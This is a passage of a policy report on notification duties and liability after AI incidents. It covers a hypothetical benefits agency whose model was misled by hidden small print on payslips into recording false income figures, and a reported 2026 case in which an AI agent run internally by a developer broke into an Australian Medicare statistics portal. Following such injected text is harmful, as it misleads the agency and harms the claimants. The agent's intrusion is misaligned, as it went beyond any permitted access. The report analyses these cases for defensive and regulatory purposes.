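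If that test applied at Eastfield, the alert at 9:10 a.m. would not have met it, because six claimants correcting their figures could have meant a software bug or a batch of bad scans. Fifteen minutes later, the analyst had seen the small print, the false figure and the resemblance to the testers' attack, which together amount to reasonable certainty. Because the agency already knew about the flaw, it reached that certainty quickly and could hardly argue that it needed a week to recognise the attack.

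The American deadlines for reporting major incidents depend on the agency's own decisions. An agency must tell CISA and OMB within one hour of determining that an incident is major, and Young expects agencies to take some time to decide. It must tell Congress within seven days of deciding that it has good grounds to believe an incident was major, even if it is not sure. The 72-hour rule prevents an agency from avoiding its report to CISA by investigating indefinitely.

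### The Medicare portal breach

In June 2026 an AI agent that OpenAI was running internally broke into an Australian government website, and the government heard about it in September. The government had not deployed the agent or accepted any risk from it, so the case is relevant only to notification.

Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events from emails and text messages released in parliament. The agent was researching medical spending without the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models. It failed to get non-public data from one health agency, then broke into a Medicare statistics portal run by another, Services Australia.

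| Date in 2026 | What happened | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| June 19 | The agent retrieves public and non-public data from the portal | 0 |
| August 12 | By this date, OpenAI's security team has documented the breach | 54 |
| September 10 | OpenAI emails a Services Australia address meant for tip-offs from the public | 83 |
| September 11 | Services Australia's security staff find the email, almost 36 hours after it arrived | 84 |
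| September 15 | They confirm that the portal has a vulnerability | 88 |
| About September 19 | The prime minister's office and national cyber security officials learn of the breach | 92 |
| September 24 | Prime Minister Anthony Albanese has made it public | 97 |

The first 54 days were mainly a failure of detection. OpenAI found the breach when it reviewed records of billions of training and evaluation runs. The next 29 days are harder to excuse, because OpenAI knew what had happened. With a 24-hour deadline starting on August 12, the warning would have come four weeks earlier.

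However, none of the duties in the first table would have set that deadline. The Cyber Resilience Act covers flaws in a manufacturer's own products, but this flaw was in Services Australia's server. An AI developer whose agent breaks into someone else's system may therefore have no specific duty under these rules to warn the owner.

Albanese said that OpenAI had taken "way too long" and that the way it gave notice was also unacceptable, according to SBS News' *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals* (2026). He said investigators did not believe the agent had accessed personal information. OpenAI apologised in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) and conceded that it should have handled its response better. It also named systems linked to three other Australian health and crime-statistics bodies, according to SBS News' *OpenAI apologises for AI models that breached Australian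 government websites* (2026).

Some of the delay was on the receiving side. Services Australia checked the tip-off address once a day, and the news took nine days to reach the prime minister's office. The wording of OpenAI's email probably added to the delay. It was about a "security vulnerability", which sounds like a flaw that someone might exploit one day, but the email went on to describe files that the model had already read.

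The benefits agency could make both mistakes. To avoid them, it should keep phone numbers for security staff at its vendor and at other agencies that use the model, and begin any warning by saying that an attack has happened. It should also send a test warning to its own public address and time how long someone senior takes to call back.

### If no data left the system

The Eastfield attack changed income figures, but no claimant's information reached anyone else. Whether anyone must still be told depends on how each law defines the harm. The European rows describe what would apply if the same attack had happened in Europe after all of these rules took effect.

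| Legal trigger | Does it cover a false income figure if no data left? |
|---|---|
| Incident, under US law | Yes. The definition includes danger to the integrity of information, as well as violations of security policy. |
| Breach of personal information, under OMB's 2017 breach memorandum | Arguable. The definition depends on someone accessing information, or potentially doing so, without permission or for an improper purpose. |
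| Major incident, under US law | Not at this scale. Unauthorised changes count towards the 100,000 people, so a much larger attack could qualify. |
| Exploited vulnerability, under the Cyber Resilience Act | Yes, if the flaw is in a product the Act covers and a malicious actor used it. |
| Serious incident, under the AI Act | Possibly. The definition covers breaches of EU laws that protect fundamental rights, and a wrongly refused benefit might involve one. |
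| Personal data breach, under the GDPR | Yes. The definition includes unauthorised alteration. |

An attack that fails partway can also count as an incident. Suppose a letter gets the model to request a stranger's file, but the database blocks the request. The American definition covers an "imminent threat" of a violation as well as an actual one, so the agency should report the attempt. The case for reporting is much weaker if the model ignores the letter.

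The Cyber Resilience Act is narrower in one respect, because it counts a vulnerability as exploited only when a malicious actor has used it. Neither the testers' white-text letter nor the social worker's innocent request to look at a brother's file would trigger the 24-hour reporting deadline. Like the Act's release rule, its reporting rule could cover an installed document reader but usually not the rented model.

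### When the agency already knew about the flaw

An agency's earlier knowledge of a vulnerability affects what it has to explain, but not its deadlines. After a major incident, Young requires the agency to give Congress a summary of its pre-attack risk assessments and to say whether the system met its security requirements at the time. The agency head must include the same information in an annual letter to OMB and the Department of Homeland Security. If Eastfield's attack had been large enough to count as a major incident, Congress would have received a summary of what R. Alvarez knew before signing.

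Claimants have no equivalent right. OMB's 2017 memorandum lists what a breach notice should contain, including what happened, which information was involved and how people can protect themselves. The list does not include whether the agency knew about the flaw. The agency should tell them anyway, since it chose the risk on their behalf. A letter to one of the underpaid claimants might read:

> On May 11 we found that small print on your April payslip had misled our software into recording your monthly pay as $2,260 instead of $1,940. As a result, we paid you too little on May 7. We have corrected your file and sent you the difference. You did nothing wrong, and you do not need to appeal. We knew before this trial began that text in a document could mislead the software. We expected our checks to catch it, but in your case they did not. If the missing money led to a late fee or a notice from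 your landlord, please call us so we can help put it right.

The agency should write to everyone whose payslip contained the line, including the 77 people for whom the model returned the right figure. They all used the same phone app, and they may be sending documents from it to banks and landlords whose software reads them too.

The vendor needs the attack's exact wording, the model version and the success rate of 63 in 140. It already knows that its model is vulnerable to prompt injection in general, so it couldn't act on a report that only repeated this. If a European customer reported an attack on an installed document reader, the report could also start the manufacturer's 24-hour reporting deadline, once the manufacturer had checked that it was credible.

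The benefits agency should send the same details that day, through a restricted channel, to other agencies using the model. It should do this itself because CISA's duty to share information and recommendations with agencies within 10 days applies to major incidents, and Eastfield's is too small. The benefits agency should have told them about the flaw before launch, but the warning is more urgent now that attackers have a wording that works 45% of the time. The phone app may also be putting that wording into documents that other agencies receive.

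### Liability after prior knowledge

In the United States, the Privacy Act lets people sue a federal agency that improperly discloses their records. They can also sue if an inaccurate record leads to a decision against them, as happened to the two claimants whom Eastfield wrongly refused. To win damages, they have to show that the agency's conduct was "intentional or willful", which courts treat as somewhat worse than gross negligence. Proof that officials knew about a flaw can help meet that standard.

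The closest precedent is the theft of records on more than 21 million people from the Office of Personnel Management, discovered in 2015. The victims alleged that the office had left its systems exposed despite years of warnings from its own inspector general. In 2019 a federal appeals court held that this could amount to willfulness and let the case continue. The parties settled for $63 million in 2022, so no court decided whether the office had acted willfully.

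Australia's privacy regulator made a similar argument in 2024 against Medibank, a private health insurer. It alleged in court that Medibank had known about security weaknesses before a breach that affected about 9.7 million people, Mi3 reports. An allegation against an insurer under Australian law is weak evidence of how an American court would treat a federal agency, but it shows that regulators also look for earlier warnings.

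The benefits agency's record could help either side. It proves that the director knew the model could return false figures, but it also shows that the agency tested the attack, added protections and set conditions for stopping, whereas the Office of Personnel Management allegedly ignored the warnings it received. The government is generally immune from negligence claims over decisions that involve policy judgement, and a documented weighing of risks and benefits may qualify for that immunity more readily than an oversight would.

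Damages are limited even when a claimant wins, because the Supreme Court ruled in 2012 that the Privacy Act compensates only financial losses. A claimant might recover a late fee caused by a false income figure, but a woman who lives in fear because the original assistant leaked her address might recover nothing. Since such harm may go uncompensated, the threat of a lawsuit is a poor substitute for preventing a leak.

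Restarting the assistant without changes would weaken the agency's legal position, because a claimant harmed by the same wording in June could cite the agency's own incident report.
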